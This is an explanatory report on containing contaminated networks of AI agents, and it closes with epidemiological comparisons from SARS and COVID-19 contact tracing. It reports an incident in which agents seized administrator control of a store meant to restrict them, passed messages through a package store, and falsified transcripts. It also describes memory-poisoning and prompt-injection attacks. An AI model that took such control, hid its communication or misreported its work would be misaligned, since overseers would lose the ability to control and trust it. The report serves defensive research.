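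The two responses differed in what else they stopped. When the false booking entered through the main planner, full quarantine shut down the assistant, so all six questions went unanswered. The cut left the assistant running, and it answered five correctly. It got the sixth wrong because it was about the room with the false booking. When the false booking reached only one room's agent, the other rooms and the lobby kept working normally.

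### Why the list of protected actions has to be right

One wrong answer out of six may be acceptable if it keeps an assistant running. The home assistant with the faulty schedule did worse. After the late alert, the optimized cut stopped every wrong lamp command, but the assistant still gave users about 33 wrong answers per run and no correct ones. The cut worked as designed, because the researchers had listed lamp commands as protected and answers as unprotected.

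This is acceptable only if a wrong answer does little harm. If the assistant worked in a hospital and told a nurse the wrong dose, the nurse might give that dose to a patient. Airlock's graph does not contain this route, which passes through a person. An answer can also disclose a password, which is harmful even if nobody acts on it.

Leaving an action off the list is like setting its H to zero in the break-even rule. The optimized cut is particularly sensitive to this mistake because it is the cut with the lowest total loss, and leaving an unlisted action open adds nothing to that total. The controller may even count unlisted actions as useful work. In simulations of the home assistant with an early alert, the cut allowed 13,556 wrong answers when the controller counted tainted answers as work worth saving. When the controller gave those answers no value, the cut blocked the faulty schedule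 in time in all 120 runs, and users got only correct answers.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a similar division. After an agent reads untrusted text, it may keep summarising and classifying, but high-risk actions are blocked or need approval. The agent can still write ordinary files, which carry a taint mark so that later readers inherit the warning. This addresses the danger that a tainted agent, if allowed to keep communicating, may contaminate one with more power.

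Zhan and colleagues simulated a rule that blocked only the protected actions of tainted agents. When contamination did not spread further, the rule was as clean as the optimized cut in 839 of 840 runs. When it did spread, the rule was clean 5.3 percentage points less often and kept 6.2 points less healthy work, because the tainted agents went on contaminating others.

OpenAI's July incident suggests how hard it would be to write a complete list of dangerous actions. Someone writing one in June would probably have included internet access, but might well have left out saving a file to the package store, which looked routine even though the agents used it to exchange messages. It would be safer to protect every action by default and exempt only those that someone has judged harmless. The operator would lose some healthy work at first, but would be less likely to overlook a dangerous action.

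### What the tests took for granted

In most of the tests, the alert correctly identified the origin of the fault. But an operator may see only a symptom, such as a wrong report, and have to work backwards. Zhan and colleagues tested this in 36 runs in which Airlock started containment from the symptom. All 27 runs of three workflows were clean. In the fourth workflow, a faulty plan had fed several branches, and all nine runs failed because the symptom was in only one of them. The true origin was second on Airlock's list of suspected origins every time. An operator who is unsure of the origin should therefore include the symptom's ancestors in the quarantine, even though this stops more healthy work.

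Airlock also assumes that agents don't try to evade it and that every important action passes through its supervising programs. Zhan and colleagues present the July incident as an example of the problem they want to solve, but in that incident OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the store that was supposed to limit them. Airlock's guarantee would fail if an agent did the same to a supervising program. The results are therefore better evidence of how Airlock handles false data and simple injections than of how it handles agents that resist containment.

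Airlock also does not repair an agent's memory. After the late alert in the home assistant test, no method produced a correct answer, because the false schedule was already in the assistant's memory. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tracing the harmful text to its source, cleaning the memory or message where it entered, and rerunning the agents downstream. In one test with agents working in a chain, attacks succeeded 52% of the time with no defence, 27% with G-Safeguard and 16% with PropGuard. PropGuard's rate is a substantial improvement, but still far too high to release the repaired agents without checking them.

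Airlock has no complete procedure for release. The optimized cut lifts its temporary holds automatically but does not restore permissions it has revoked. Full quarantine holds tainted files permanently. An agent that reads a tainted file to correct it becomes tainted itself, which made the controller recalculate its response 23 times while the coding agents repaired their document. As future work, Zhan and colleagues suggest letting a person approve a repaired file and remove its taint.

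The most serious failure came when the researchers expanded the system to 63 agents and spread them over 16, 32 or 63 simulated sites on two computers. The controller still made most decisions in under half a second, but it fell behind in reading the logs, typically by 52 to 91 seconds at 63 sites. Airlock did not complete its second step in any of the 22 runs, and only one run was clean. The simulator had predicted that every run at 32 sites would be clean because it assumed that the controller received logs instantly. Its favourable results may therefore not hold for large systems.

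Airlock did detect that its records were incomplete, and it released none of its holds while those runs were in progress. But it could not stop tainted agents before it received the logs showing that they were tainted. Until the controller can keep up, an operator with dozens of busy agents may have to pause all of them first and then use the graph to decide which to release.

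## Tracing descendants when the records are incomplete

In Airlock's 63-agent test, the logs arrived late. In other systems, the record linking an agent to its ancestor may be permanently missing, because nobody made one or the agent's own software erased it. The provenance graph then has no path from the ancestor to a contaminated descendant, so a quarantine that follows the graph leaves that descendant running.

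### How a memory loses its source

After a task, many agents use a language model to condense what happened into a few short memories that they can look up later. These memories often leave out where the information came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that says to resume a particular workflow for future monitor setup. The model saves this as a note about the user's own workflow. In a later task, the agent finds the note and follows it because it now looks like the user's habit.

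Xu and colleagues call this memory provenance laundering. The saved note contains no suspicious wording, so a filter that looks for injected instructions won't flag it. Merging memories makes the problem worse. If a model combines a user's request with advice from a web page, a record with room for only one source may omit the web page.

The researchers tested six small open-weight models on 96 malicious cases based on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks. Depending on the model, 95.8% to 100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. Few of these memories caused immediate damage. With one model, 95 of the 96 memories hid their source in this way, but only 8 of the 96 cases led to an unauthorised action in the next task. An operator who searched only for unauthorised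 actions would have missed nearly all of the poisoned memories.

These rates come from models much weaker than current ones, and the instructions for writing memories did not ask the models to track sources. They show what happens when a developer has not thought about tracking sources, which may be common.

### Keeping the source attached

In Xu and colleagues' defence, the software around the model labels each memory with a source and a trust level, which the model cannot change. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external content, trusted tools, the user's history, things the user has confirmed, and system settings. A claim supported by several sources gets the level of the least trusted one.

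When the agent proposes an action, the software finds the memories that supplied details such as an account number, and compares their trust level with the action's risk. A memory from a web page can justify a search, but sending an email, buying something or changing a password requires the user to have confirmed that particular target.

The researchers also built 629 attacks and 97 legitimate, confirmed actions from records of real agent runs. The defence stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action when the labels were intact. A filter that looked for risky content let 52% of the attacks through and blocked 23% of the legitimate actions. Asking a model to work out each memory's source from its wording did no better. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a lenient one let 98% of the attacks through. The label therefore has to be attached before a model rewrites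 the text.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The defence blocks any risky action that lacks a confirmation, and the test defined an attack as a risky action without one. The tests with damaged labels are more informative:

| Damage to the labels | Attacks that got through | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of sources missing | 0% | 88.7% |
| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81.4% |
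| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risky actions marked as harmless | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing source labels stopped healthy work, but false ones let attacks through, so when a memory's source is unknown, the system should leave the label blank instead of filling in a guess.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, describes a separate benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, whose results support the general approach. The benchmark tested labels stating what each memory may authorise. In 350 pairs of cases, the labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, and the agents completed about as many authorised tasks as before. Neither test covered a group of agents passing memories to one another.

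### Influence without copied text

Source labels on memories still miss some contamination, because an attacker can affect what an agent reads without writing any of it. Some agents share a memory organised as a graph, in which links connect records that mention the same people or things. When an agent asks a question, the software uses the links to choose a few relevant records. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows that a compromised agent can change which records the software chooses by adding links alone.

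In their example, an agent has to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. The attacker adds six links that push an unrelated but genuine passage to the top of the results, and the agent pays the wrong author. Everything the agent read is authentic, so an investigator who traces it back to its sources finds nothing wrong. But the payment depends on the attacker, as the shortlist of suppliers did in the earlier example.

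Discarding every record within two steps of a suspect link did more harm than doing nothing. The agent received the correct record on 50% of the attacked queries without any defence, but on only 17% when the researchers discarded these records. The attacker's links ended beside the victim's own records, so those records were discarded too.

Blocking everything the other party wrote stopped the attack. But in a memory of two-person conversations, it reduced the share of needed records retrieved by 17.9 percentage points, because many answers depended on what the other person had said. Fei and colleagues found a narrower rule that avoided this loss by counting a link only if it touches a record by the writer who added the link. In another test, the attack made 70% of 66 correct answers wrong without the rule and only one wrong with it. The rule works only if the memory stores who added each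 link, so the lineage records must include this too.

### How missing links add up

Suppose each link in a lineage record survives with probability 0.9, and each descendant has only one path back to the ancestor. The operator can trace a third-generation descendant only if all three links survive, and the probability of that is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%. The table applies this calculation to the earlier example, in which each agent spawns five others and the transmission rate is 0.3.

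| Generation | Share found | Agents found | Contaminated agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.5 of 5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 81% | 20 of 25 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 73% | 91 of 125 | 0.91 |

The operator intends to isolate all 155 descendants but finds only about 116. On average, 1.5 of the missing 39 are contaminated. At a harm of 100 each, they cause about 150 in total, nearly as much as the loss from isolating the whole family. To find 90% of the third generation, the operator would need a record with about 96.5% of its links intact.

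Descendants are also lost in groups, since one missing link to a first-generation agent hides that agent, its 5 children and 25 grandchildren. Extra paths help because the operator needs only one complete path to see that an agent was exposed. With two separate three-step paths, the chance of finding a third-generation agent rises to 93%, or 87% if both paths begin with the same link.

This arithmetic assumes that links disappear at random. Laundering removes them where outside content enters a memory, which is also where injections enter. A record that keeps 90% of its links overall may therefore keep far fewer of the links needed to trace an injection.

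### Rebuilding lineage from the logs

An operator could avoid missing links by marking everything an agent writes as derived from everything it has read, but that brings back dependency explosion. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents a more selective tool, NeuroTaint, which analyzes an agent's log after a run to identify which outside sources affected its sensitive actions.

NeuroTaint labels each stored memory with its outside source. If an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on Monday and retrieves it on Thursday, the label comes back with it. When the agent then does something sensitive, such as sending a report, NeuroTaint compares that action with each source whose label reaches the action. It checks first for a unique marker it had added to the source, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning, both in the whole document and in short passages.

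If NeuroTaint finds no matching text, it checks whether the suspect source influenced the agent without being copied. It gives a language model the agent's history, with the source replaced by something neutral, and has the model predict whether the agent would still have taken the action. Retro does a similar check on ordinary programs by running them again. A model's prediction takes much less work than a rerun but is weaker evidence.

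The test used 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Outside content was meant to reach or influence a sensitive action in half of the scenarios but not in the rest. The baseline was FIDES, a system that labels data and enforces rules about where it may go.

| System | Affected, found | Affected, missed | Unaffected, flagged | Unaffected, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 | 184 |
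| FIDES | 108 | 92 | 106 | 94 |

NeuroTaint's precision, the share of flagged cases that were affected, was 0.921. Its recall, the share of affected cases that it flagged, was 0.935. FIDES had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540, about what flagging cases by coin toss would achieve.

FIDES did poorly in part because it treats a path from a source to an action as strong evidence of influence, and so judges contamination by exposure. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, perhaps because it fits them poorly, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. The NeuroTaint researchers also designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence their system looks for.

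Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that models had reworded several times or that agents had retrieved much later. With Mem0, a popular memory system, it found only 7 of 10 affected cases. These misses will be more common among distant descendants, which receive the most heavily rewritten text.

NeuroTaint also cannot help an operator who installs it after the incident, because it has to add its markers and labels while the agents run. It needs accurate logs too, but OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts in July. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, found few systems with reported protection against log tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain from source to final action.

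### What the error rates mean for 1,000 agents

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 descendants, of which 100 are contaminated, and isolates every agent that NeuroTaint flags. At the error rates from the test, NeuroTaint flags about 93 of the contaminated agents and misses 6 or 7. It also flags 72 of the 900 healthy agents (8%), so about 56% of the isolated agents are contaminated. Precision was higher in the test, at 92%, because half of the test cases were affected, compared with a tenth of these agents. If 10 of the 1,000 were contaminated, about 11% of the isolated agents would be. With FIDES's error rates and 100 contaminated agents, the operator would miss 46 of them and isolate 477 healthy ones.

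Whether the check is worth using depends on how much harm a contaminated agent does compared with a needless isolation. Suppose H is 100 and C is 1. Without the check, each agent has a 10% chance of contamination, so an operator would isolate all 1,000, for a total loss of 1,000. After the check, an agent that NeuroTaint did not flag has a 0.8% chance, just below the 1% threshold, so the operator can release about 835 agents. Isolating the rest adds about 165 to the loss and the missed agents add about 650, for a total of 815. If one contaminated agent did more than about 128 times as much harm as one needless isolation, the operator would do better to keep all 1,000 isolated.

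A second check can make matters worse. Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge which of the 203 cases flagged by NeuroTaint were unsafe. It rejected all 16 false alarms, but also 8 cases that were truly affected. Among the 1,000 agents, the same review would eliminate the false quarantines but raise missed descendants from 6.5 to 10.5. The total cost would rise to about 1,140, which is higher than the cost of isolating everyone.

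These figures come from agents running GPT-4.1 mini, an old and fairly weak model. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. This drop overstates any decline in the tracing itself, because stronger models stopped some attacks before any sensitive action took place, and the benchmark still counted those cases as missed.

### When an agent's ancestry is unknown

Some gaps in the records are visible, such as a missing entry for an agent's parent. The operator can treat that agent as hostile, treat it as clean, or remove only its most dangerous powers.

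*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) checks each action before it happens and requires the agent's model to name the earlier step that supplied each detail. If the named step does not exist, it marks the source as unknown and treats it as adversarial. The best argument for this rule is that if a missing label counted as clean, an attacker could make anything look safe by removing its label.

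Agent-Sentry may allow an action with an unknown source. If its first check is inconclusive and the detail in question is not on a list from earlier legitimate runs, a second model compares the action with what the user asked for. On its own benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. On unfamiliar tasks that took more of their details from outside documents, the same version allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. CaMeL, a stricter system, blocked 99.3% of attacks in a related test but allowed just 31% of legitimate runs. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that an attacker may have hijacked the model that reports the sources. Their cross-checks against the original text catch only some false reports.

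Treating agents with no recorded parent as clean makes sense if gaps in the records are common and have innocent causes. If a company's records lack 10% of parent links, most of these agents will have nothing to do with the incident, and stopping all of them could cause more disruption than the compromise. But this policy is safe only if agents cannot edit the records and the operator can easily undo any damage.

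Restricting an agent's riskiest powers is often the best choice, because a few powers usually account for most of the possible harm. Suppose full isolation causes a loss of 1 unit and prevents all 100 units of harm, while blocking payments, outgoing messages and deletions causes a loss of 0.2 units and prevents 90 units of harm. The table gives the expected total loss under each policy.

| Chance of contamination | Leave alone | Restrict risky powers | Isolate fully |
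|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.2 | 1 |

With these numbers, restriction has the lowest expected loss when the chance of contamination is between about 0.2% and 8%. An operator who can't estimate the chance precisely may still be confident that it falls in a range this wide.

Xu and colleagues' defence lets an agent use memories from web pages for a search but not for a purchase. Memories with no known source cannot justify any tool call by themselves. In 50 test cases where an action lacked enough support, one confirmation from the user let it proceed. The researchers did not test whether people who receive many confirmation requests start approving them without reading them.

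The Airlock simulations showed that a restricted agent can still contaminate others through what it writes. The operator should therefore also stop an agent of unknown ancestry from writing to shared memory, or attach a warning to everything it writes there. If the agent's record shows signs of tampering, full isolation is the better choice.

### Repairing agent memory

Chen and colleagues recommend that an operator who finds a poisoned memory isolate it and save its lineage before deleting it, because the memory may be the only evidence of what else came from it. Deleting it can also do very little to stop an attack. They cite SkillJack, an attack on agents that turn their experience into skills, which are saved procedures for later tasks. After the SkillJack researchers deleted the original poisoned records, 80% of the attacks carried by skills still worked.

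The survey's recommendations amount to a repair in five steps:

1. Stop agents from using the suspect memory, and save a copy of it with its links.
2. List everything derived from it, including summaries, skills, workflow rules, cached plans, permissions and shared files.
3. Correct, restrict or delete each item.
4. Test whether the bad influence returns, including after the agents have started learning again.
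5. Report what the repair covered and what it could not reach.

Researchers have tested only parts of this procedure. SafeEvolve, one of the systems in the survey, rewrites unsafe instructions in skills and retires skills with bad records. In its tests, agents did not retrieve the retired skills again. This is good evidence that an operator can repair a skill, but the tests did not follow other things derived from it. PropGuard reaches agents downstream of a cleaned memory, but its repairs are not reliable. Chen and colleagues drew on 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing descendants, so the procedure as a whole remains a recommendation. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent records also lists evaluating recovery as an open problem.

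The test after a repair has to look for unsafe stored skills as well as bad behaviour. SkillMisevo-Bench, another benchmark in the survey, examined 21 configurations of agents that write their own skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. An operator who tested only for harm in a fresh session would have cleared six configurations that had written unsafe skills. It is safer to also search the stored skills and give the agents tasks likely to bring the suspect ones into use.

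Chen and colleagues also argue that a claim of recovery should cover only the descendants that the operator discovered. In the illustration with 90% of links intact, an operator could truthfully report having repaired every known descendant while 39 of the 155 remained unrepaired. The checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July shows how easily an incomplete search can seem complete. A useful report would name the places nobody could search, such as another company's copy of a shared file, or a model with no recorded ancestry that was trained on the agents' output. It could also estimate how much of the lineage record is missing. If the operator reconstructs 100 links by hand from the raw logs and finds that the record lacks 10 of them, readers can estimate how many descendants the repair missed.

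## SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in Vietnam: how many rings of contacts to isolate

At the start of an epidemic, health authorities have no lineage record. They build one by asking patients whom they met, then decide how far along the chain of contacts to isolate people, most of whom will prove healthy. They did this by hand on a huge scale against SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2003 and against COVID-19 in Vietnam in 2020. Both efforts recorded how many contacts fell ill, and operators of AI agents mostly lack comparable data.

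### Beijing: who needed to be in quarantine

Beijing had 2,521 probable cases of SARS between March and July 2003 and quarantined about 30,000 people. The US CDC report *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* estimates that the city could have quarantined 66% fewer people by isolating only those who had met a patient who was already ill.

The estimate comes from a survey in one district, Haidian, which had quarantined 5,186 people by late May. The head of the district's disease control centre chose five precincts, and 1,028 quarantined people there filled in a questionnaire about their contact with patients. *Efficiency of the quarantine system during the epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), a Chinese account of the same survey, reports that 2.3% of them developed SARS in quarantine. Everyone who fell ill was among the 37% who had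 been in direct contact with a patient while the patient had symptoms. The illness developed in 6.3% of that group and in 31% of those who had nursed a sick patient. By this account, quarantining only people who had direct contact with a patient with symptoms could have reduced the number quarantined by 63%.

About a quarter of the people surveyed had met a patient, but only before the patient's symptoms began. None of them fell ill, which suggests that SARS did not spread at that stage. When a contact happened therefore mattered as much as whether it happened, as in Airlock's timing rule.

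The survey found no cases among some 650 people, which is compatible with a risk of up to 0.73%. If the 63% applied to the whole city, it would cover about 19,000 people, of whom about 140 would have been infected at that risk. Under the break-even rule, quarantining them all could still have been right if one infected person at large did more than about 137 times as much harm as one needless quarantine. People who fell ill also had more reason to remember a sick colleague than people who stayed well, which would make the group without such contact look safer than it was. Officials who had to decide in April also did not have the survey's results, because it ended in May.

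### Taiwan and Ontario: the yield of a wider ring

Taiwan quarantined more widely. CDC's *Use of Quarantine to Prevent Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* reports that 131,132 people had been quarantined by the end of the epidemic. Of these, 50,319 were close contacts of patients, including classmates who had shared a lesson of more than an hour and passengers who had spent an hour on the same bus. The other 80,813 were travellers from affected areas. Only 112 of the contacts (0.22%) and 21 of the travellers (0.03%) were diagnosed with suspected or probable SARS.

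Two other studies show how quickly the risk falls with distance. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of control measures implemented in the severe acute respiratory syndrome outbreak*, followed 2,195 quarantined close contacts in five Beijing districts. Bondy, Russell and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario*, sorted 8,498 contacts in Ontario by how close they had come to a patient.

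| Place | Type of contact | Share who became ill |
|---|---|---|
| Haidian, Beijing | Nursed a patient with symptoms | 31% |
| Haidian, Beijing | Any direct contact with a patient with symptoms | 6.3% |
| Five Beijing districts | Husband or wife | 15.4% |
| Five Beijing districts | Work or school | 0.36% |
| Ontario | Half an hour or more within a metre | 6.2% |
| Ontario | Three more distant levels of contact | 0.43%, 0.13% and 0% |
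| Taiwan | Family member | 0.33% |
| Taiwan | Within three rows on a flight | 0.36% |
| Taiwan | Arrival from an affected area | 0.03% |

Taiwan's figure for family members is surprisingly low compared with Beijing's figure for spouses. One likely reason is that Taiwan also quarantined the contacts of people who were only suspected of having SARS. If a suspected patient had a different illness, the family had never been exposed. Diagnoses were uncertain even for people who fell ill in quarantine. Of the 108 people diagnosed there who had throat swabs, 21 tested positive, although a negative swab does not rule out SARS. Similarly, an operator who identifies the wrong agent as the compromised ancestor can fill a quarantine with healthy descendants.

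Taiwan's quarantine took a lot of time and money. People spent about 1.3 million days in quarantine, at ten days or more each. Taiwan paid each person who completed it the equivalent of $147, or as much as $19 million in total, and also provided meals, day care and daily checks by phone or visit. Health officials monitored 4,063 people at home by video. They fined only 286 people for breaking quarantine.

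These counts cannot show how many infections quarantine prevented, because Taiwan introduced fever screening, masks and dedicated SARS hospitals at the same time. Hsieh, King and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of quarantine on the 2003 SARS outbreak*, tried to separate the effects with a mathematical model. They estimated that quarantining contacts prevented about 461 cases and 62 deaths, or roughly one case for every 109 contacts quarantined. Quarantining travellers reduced cases and deaths in the model by only about 5%, although travellers made up more than 60% of those quarantined. *Optimizing severe acute respiratory syndrome response strategies* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion from later records, and calculates that limiting quarantine to people with known exposure would have reduced the number quarantined by about 64%.

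Bondy and colleagues instead compared patients directly. In Ontario, 65 patients were already in quarantine when their symptoms began and 267 were not. The quarantined patients infected 0.133 fewer people each on average, so preventing one infection took 7.5 quarantined patients. The paper's abstract describes this as 7.5 exposed people, but the calculation counts only people who turned out to have SARS. Most exposed people did not, so the number who would need to be quarantined is much higher. At Ontario's infection rates, preventing one infection would have meant quarantining about 120 of the closest contacts, 1,700 contacts at the next level of closeness, or 5,800 at the level after that. These figures are uncertain, because a check better suited to the small sample could not rule out that quarantine had no effect.

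### Cases outside every ring

Quarantining more contacts of known patients does not stop the spread from patients nobody has identified. Taiwan quarantined 131,132 people, but only 45 developed probable SARS while in quarantine, about 7% of the island's 671 probable cases. Much of the epidemic came from unrecognised cases in hospitals, whose contacts nobody was tracing.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2004), in *Risk Factors for SARS among Persons without Known Contact with SARS Patients*, report that a large proportion of Beijing's SARS patients also could not name anyone with SARS whom they had met. They compared 94 such patients with 281 healthy residents and found that the patients were more likely to have visited a fever clinic, where hospitals sent people who might have SARS. A clinic visit may have exposed people to patients whose names they never learned. An agent that picks up an injection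 from a shared file can be just as hard to link to its source.

### Vietnam's numbered rings

Vietnam numbered people by how many steps of contact separated them from a confirmed COVID-19 case. An F0 had tested positive, an F1 was a close contact of an F0, an F2 was a close contact of an F1, and so on. Generations of agents can be numbered the same way. Under the standard rules described in *Nosocomial Coronavirus Disease Outbreak Containment, Hanoi, Vietnam, March–April 2020*, F1s went to a government quarantine centre and took a test, while F2s and F3s stayed at home under monitoring.

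A doctor interviewed by the provincial newspaper Báo Trà Vinh (2021) explained that the two kinds of quarantine matched two levels of risk. F1s might already carry the virus without symptoms, so they needed close supervision by medical staff. Home quarantine is also less of a burden than a quarantine centre, so under the break-even rule it is worth imposing at a lower chance of infection. The same reasoning applies to restricting an agent's riskiest powers.

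Officials widened the rings when they could not tell who had met whom. After an outbreak at Bach Mai Hospital in Hanoi in March 2020, they counted everyone who had visited the hospital in an eleven-day period as an F1, whether or not they had known contact with a patient, and sent F2s to quarantine centres too. *Prevent and control cross-transmission of COVID-19 in hospital settings* reports 46 confirmed cases, more than 15,000 people tested or quarantined (over 300 per case), and 40,000 traced.

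The best figures by ring come from *Policy Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Vietnam*, which sorted the country's first 413 cases. It lists 24 F0s who started chains of infection, 48 infected F1s, 12 infected F2s, one F3 and one F4. These counts leave out the number of people isolated in each ring, so they do not give infection rates.

Data from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. *Associated factors in SARS-CoV-2 infection among close contacts during the zero-COVID policy* found infections in 1.4% of 31,278 close contacts in a district of Shenzhen, China. At that rate, Vietnam's 48 infected F1s would imply about 3,400 F1s. If each had six close contacts, Vietnam would have had about 20,000 F2s, and the 12 infected F2s would be about 1 in 1,700. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but infection was probably far rarer in the second ring than in the first.

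Large outbreaks required isolation on a scale that few employers of AI agents would accept. *Stress and Associated Factors among Frontline Healthcare Workers in the COVID-19 Epicenter* reports that Da Nang had 15,120 people in quarantine centres and another 15,079 quarantined at home in the summer of 2020. The city tested 208,028 people, more than a fifth of its residents. Vietnam later made release easier. The Ministry of Health's 2021 guidance on home isolation, *Hướng dẫn tạm thời về cách ly y tế tại nhà*, allowed F1s (direct contacts of a confirmed case) to move home after seven days in a centre if they tested negative on the seventh.

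### Did the rings keep Vietnam's numbers low?

By May 18, 2020, Vietnam had found 324 cases, or 3.4 per million people. *Describing the pattern of the COVID-19 epidemic in Vietnam* compares this with 43.7 per million in Thailand and 220 in Malaysia. But Vietnam had also closed its schools at the end of January, cancelled public events, suspended public transport and stopped incoming international flights in mid-March. Laos, which tied with Vietnam for first place in a ranking of how strict countries' measures were, had 3.2 cases per million. Strict general measures may therefore explain much of Vietnam's success, though a country can also report few cases because it tests few people or receives few infected travellers.

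The infection counts for each ring give some evidence that isolation itself helped. Each F0 infected an average of two F1s, but each infected F1 infected an average of only 0.25 people. School closures and flight bans affected both groups, so they cannot easily explain this eightfold drop. The main difference between the groups is that officials had usually isolated the F1s by the time they became infectious, whereas nobody had known about the F0s. This comparison is imperfect too, because the general rules tightened during the period and the study selected F0s who had started chains. It also supports isolating the first ring more than isolating the second.

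A faster-spreading variant then overwhelmed the system. *The latency time of SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant in infection- and vaccine-naive individuals* reports that Ho Chi Minh City had almost no community transmission until May 2021, under the same tracing rules and an almost complete border closure. The Delta variant arrived in April, probably through a single introduction, and by mid-July 22,097 people had tested positive. The border closure may have kept the city safe until then, in which case isolating rings of contacts had not been severely tested before. Isolating those rings may also have worked against the earlier virus, but tracers could not keep up with Delta.

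### When a second ring pays

Isolating F2s helps only if F1s have already infected some of them. Whether that has happened depends on the latent period, the time between catching an infection and being able to pass it on.

Suppose a disease has a latent period of three days, after which each infected person infects someone every two days on average. A patient has 100 close contacts, five of whom caught the disease on the same day. Each of the 100 has 20 other contacts, which makes 2,000 F2s. The table shows what tracers would find if they isolated everyone in both rings after different delays.

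| Days from the F1s' infection to isolation | Infected F1s | Infected F2s | F2s isolated for each infected F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | None infected |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 800 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 400 |
| 6 | 5 | 7.5 | 267 |

Isolating the second ring on day 3 achieves nothing, because no one in it is infected yet. By day 5 it holds as many infected people as the first, and after day 6 the earliest F2s start to infect F3s. In general, the number of rings that can contain an infected person is the delay divided by the latent period, rounded up. *The effect of delay on contact tracing* (2016) also finds that this ratio determines how well tracing works, and that the benefit of tracing a patient's contacts falls exponentially as the delay grows.

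For agents, the latent period can be very short. If an agent takes two minutes to read a poisoned note and pass it on, and the operator acts an hour later, the contamination may have spread through 30 generations. A fixed rule such as "isolate two generations" would then fail, unless the transmission rate was so low that the contamination had already died out. Responding faster helps more than isolating another ring of contacts, because cutting the delay from an hour to four minutes would leave at most two generations to isolate.

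*The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* (Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek, 2006) compares two ways of tracing. In one-step tracing, officials quarantine a patient's contacts but trace no further until one of them develops symptoms. In repeated tracing, officials test the contacts and immediately trace the contacts of anyone infected. Vietnam's definitions included repeated tracing, since an F1 who tested positive became a confirmed case and that person's contacts became F1s.

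Testing the first ring makes the second much smaller. In the example, only five of the 100 F1s are infected. Once tracers identify those five, they need to isolate only 100 F2s instead of 2,000. On day 5, one in 20 of those 100 would be infected. If the results take another day, tracers can isolate all 2,000 F2s while they wait and then release 1,900 of them.

Klinkenberg and colleagues measured each method by the share of contacts that officials must trace to make an epidemic shrink. Suppose each patient infects 1.5 people before detection. If officials trace a share *p* of contacts and quarantine them all before they become infectious, only the untraced contacts go on to infect others, so each patient effectively causes

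1.5 × (1 − *p*)

further infections that matter. This falls below 1 when *p* is more than a third. In the model, tracing a third of contacts is about enough for smallpox when each patient infects that many people, even with some delay. SARS needs less than a third, because some patients go undetected for a long time and infect many others, and tracing back from those others finds them. Influenza spreads so soon after infection that one-step tracing hardly works even without delay.

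Repeated tracing helped most when one-step tracing was close to working. For smallpox and SARS, where one-step tracing already worked, it mainly gave officials an extra day or two. For influenza it made a larger difference, but probably not enough to control the disease. If infection spreads faster than tracers can follow it, the group they have to trace grows without limit.

Extra rings also matter most near this boundary in other models. *Recursive contact tracing in Reed-Frost epidemic models* (2021) finds that when an epidemic is far out of control, tracing has little effect however many steps it takes. Closer to control, tracing reduced the final size of the epidemic by about 15% to 20%. *Epidemics with asymptomatic transmission* (2020) reports a more optimistic result from its model, in which enough steps can stop any disease, even one that spreads without symptoms, but only if a large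 enough share of people take part in the tracing. For agents, the equivalent of high participation is a lineage record with few missing links.

### A second ring in a real town

Contact data from Haslemere, a town in southern England, show how much spread a second ring can prevent and how many people it can isolate. A BBC project used phones to record the movements of 468 residents for three days. Epidemiologists then simulated COVID-19 outbreaks among them, assuming that tracers found 90% of contacts and that everyone told to isolate did so.

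| Response | Share infected after 70 days (median) |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Isolate people with symptoms | 66% |
| Also quarantine their contacts | 48% |
| Also quarantine contacts of contacts | 16% |

Adding the second ring prevented about 150 more infections among the 468 people. But it put 43% of them in quarantine at the peak of the outbreak, and 26% were still in quarantine in the tenth week.

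Much of the benefit came from isolating people who were not infected, so the second ring worked as a local lockdown. When the epidemiologists simulated testing people in quarantine and releasing those with negative results, the share infected under the two-ring policy rose from 16% to 52%. It also rose when they assumed a perfect test, because the released people were healthy but returned to a town where the virus was spreading widely and caught it there.

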